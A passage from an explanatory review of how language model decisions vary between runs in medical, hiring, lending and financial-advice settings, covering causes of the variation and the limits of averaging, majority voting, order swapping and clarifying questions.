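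Reasoning usually made choices between gambles more consistent, but it did not reliably do the same for medical advice. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts* measured agreement between runs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. With an ordinary prompt, the reasoning version of GPT-5.1 scored 0.69 and the instant version 0.90. With a prompt that described how to think through the case, the reasoning version scored 0.75 and the instant version 0.62.

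An agent's actions can vary between runs even when its score does not. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models five times on each of 50 tasks in a simulated patient record system. At temperature 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of them, it placed an order in some runs but not in others. The benchmark failed all five runs in 22 of the 43 tasks, so the grades did not show the variation there. Larger models may well do better.

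When language models compare job candidates, the order of the résumés can affect the choice more than their quality does. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that all four models tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When the stronger one came first, two models picked the weaker résumé more than half the time. *HALF* (2025) changed only the demographic cues in a résumé and found that decisions flipped in 9.1% of cases for Claude 4 and 37% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of those flips could be ordinary variation between runs, which researchers can measure by resubmitting the same résumé.

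Evidence on repeated lending decisions is scarcer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example in which a model approved a loan application written in flawless English but rejected one with the same financial details and frequent grammatical errors. A single example isn't enough to estimate how often such reversals happen.

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) audited language models' financial advice using a survey that asked American households about their willingness to take financial risks in 2007 and again in 2009. In 41% of households, the same person gave a different answer the second time. The researchers described 800 of these households to seven models, once with each answer and with everything else fixed, and asked what share of savings to put in stocks.

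When the survey answer changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 0.6 to 4.2 points when the researchers repeated an identical prompt. *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, NTU Singapore's summary of a 2025 study, also reports that models repeat themselves more than people do but react more sharply to small changes in the situation. Advice should depend on the client's attitude to risk, so the movement is not an error in itself, but one survey answer is a noisy measure of that attitude, and the models responded as if it were nearly exact.

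### Causes that look alike

A user who gets two different recommendations can't tell from the answers why they differ. The causes need different tests.

| Cause | How to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Repeat the identical request at the normal temperature |
| Non-deterministic computation | Repeat it at temperature 0, if the provider applies that setting |
| A silent model update | Record the exact version and rerun old requests |
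| Wording | Compare reworded requests with equally many unchanged repeats |
| Missing aims | State what the user wants and see whether the variation shrinks |

A model's decision is most likely to change between runs when the case is close. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran Jev, a model that returns a verdict with a probability, five times on graded answers. In one set, every verdict that changed had an average probability within 10 points of 50%. But a few runs don't reliably identify close cases. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), DeepSeek approved 65 requests in some but not all of four runs. Over 34 more runs, only 24 of the 65 had approval rates between 25% and 75%.

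Setting the temperature to 0 removes sampling but does not always remove the variation. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models predict which of 2,258 students would score above a cut-off for depression. Repeated runs gave conflicting predictions for 23.6% of students with a GPT model and 1.5% with a Gemini model, and temperature 0 did not clearly fix the GPT model's inconsistency. A likely reason is the rounding differences on shared servers described in the first section. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran their models on their own equipment and got exactly reproducible output when the models always took the top-scoring token.

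Updates are harder to detect because a model's name can stay the same when the model changes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested "jev-latest" in its main runs and did not record which version answered. Fixed versions can also become unavailable. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* could not recheck two Claude models at another temperature because the provider had already retired them.

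*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) points out that when rewording a résumé changes a model's screening decision, the new decision may be the correct one.

When a request doesn't state what the user wants, a model's answers can vary in ways that no technical setting will remove. The hospital cases were a few lines long and left out how the patient weighed a stroke against another bleed. The watch buyer had no stated needs or budget. If two answers are each reasonable for some user, alternating between them reflects missing information in the request.

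### Averaging, voting and asking

Averaging over runs reduces only the part of the error that changes from run to run. Ford and colleagues derive this for their price questions. If $Q$ answers have to fit $r$ values, each question gets $n$ runs with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\delta_c$ is the lasting conflict in question $c$, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{Q-r}{Q}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{1}{Q}\sum_c\delta_c^2$$

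More runs shrink the first term and leave the second untouched. Andrews and Sarkar's averaged forecasts, which stayed incoherent, fit this pattern.

A majority vote has the same limit and can lower accuracy. The table shows how often the majority is right when each run has an independent 70% or 40% chance of being right.

| Runs | Each run right 70% of the time | Each run right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
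| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 21 | 97% | 17% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs strengthens whatever the model already favors. If a model usually picks the weaker résumé when it comes second, the majority of 21 runs in that order will pick it more often than a single run would. Polling several models doesn't help if they share the bias, and all four models in *Can AI Judge You?* favored the second position. Voting also hides disagreement between runs. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* took the majority of three GPT-5.4 Thinking runs for each of 30 patients, and a doctor who sees only the majority can't tell a two-to-one split from a unanimous answer.

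Asking in both orders and averaging the results is meant to reduce position bias, but it requires a second call. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested this method on four models that judge which of two answers is better. Accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +1.4 percentage points across three test sets. The benefit should be larger where position decides more of the choices, as with similar résumés, but swapping the order doesn't correct a bias against a name or a dialect.

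Bakshi and colleagues paid about \$98 for 47,264 requests, so asking a question ten times and averaging the answers would cost around two cents. In their audit, however, averaging could have removed only the few points of variation between identical prompts. They tried three other remedies.

One version of the prompt warned that people's answers to the risk question are unreliable. In a test on 200 households, this warning cut the average shift in advice after a one-step change in the answer from 33.5 points to 17.8, but it also halved the response to changes that the client had confirmed. In the main audit, the warning raised the recommended share of stocks for clients who refused all financial risk from 4% to 22%. Adding three more questions about investing made the advice more cautious but did not make it clearly steadier relative to the differences between clients.

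The third remedy was to ask the client about the changed answer. When the client said the change was a mistake, the leftover movement fell to 1.9 points. When the client said it was deliberate, the models responded slightly more than they had without asking. The researchers wrote both the question and the client's clear replies, so the result is a best case. A deployed model would first have to notice that the new answer conflicted with an old one, and real clients may not know which answer they meant.
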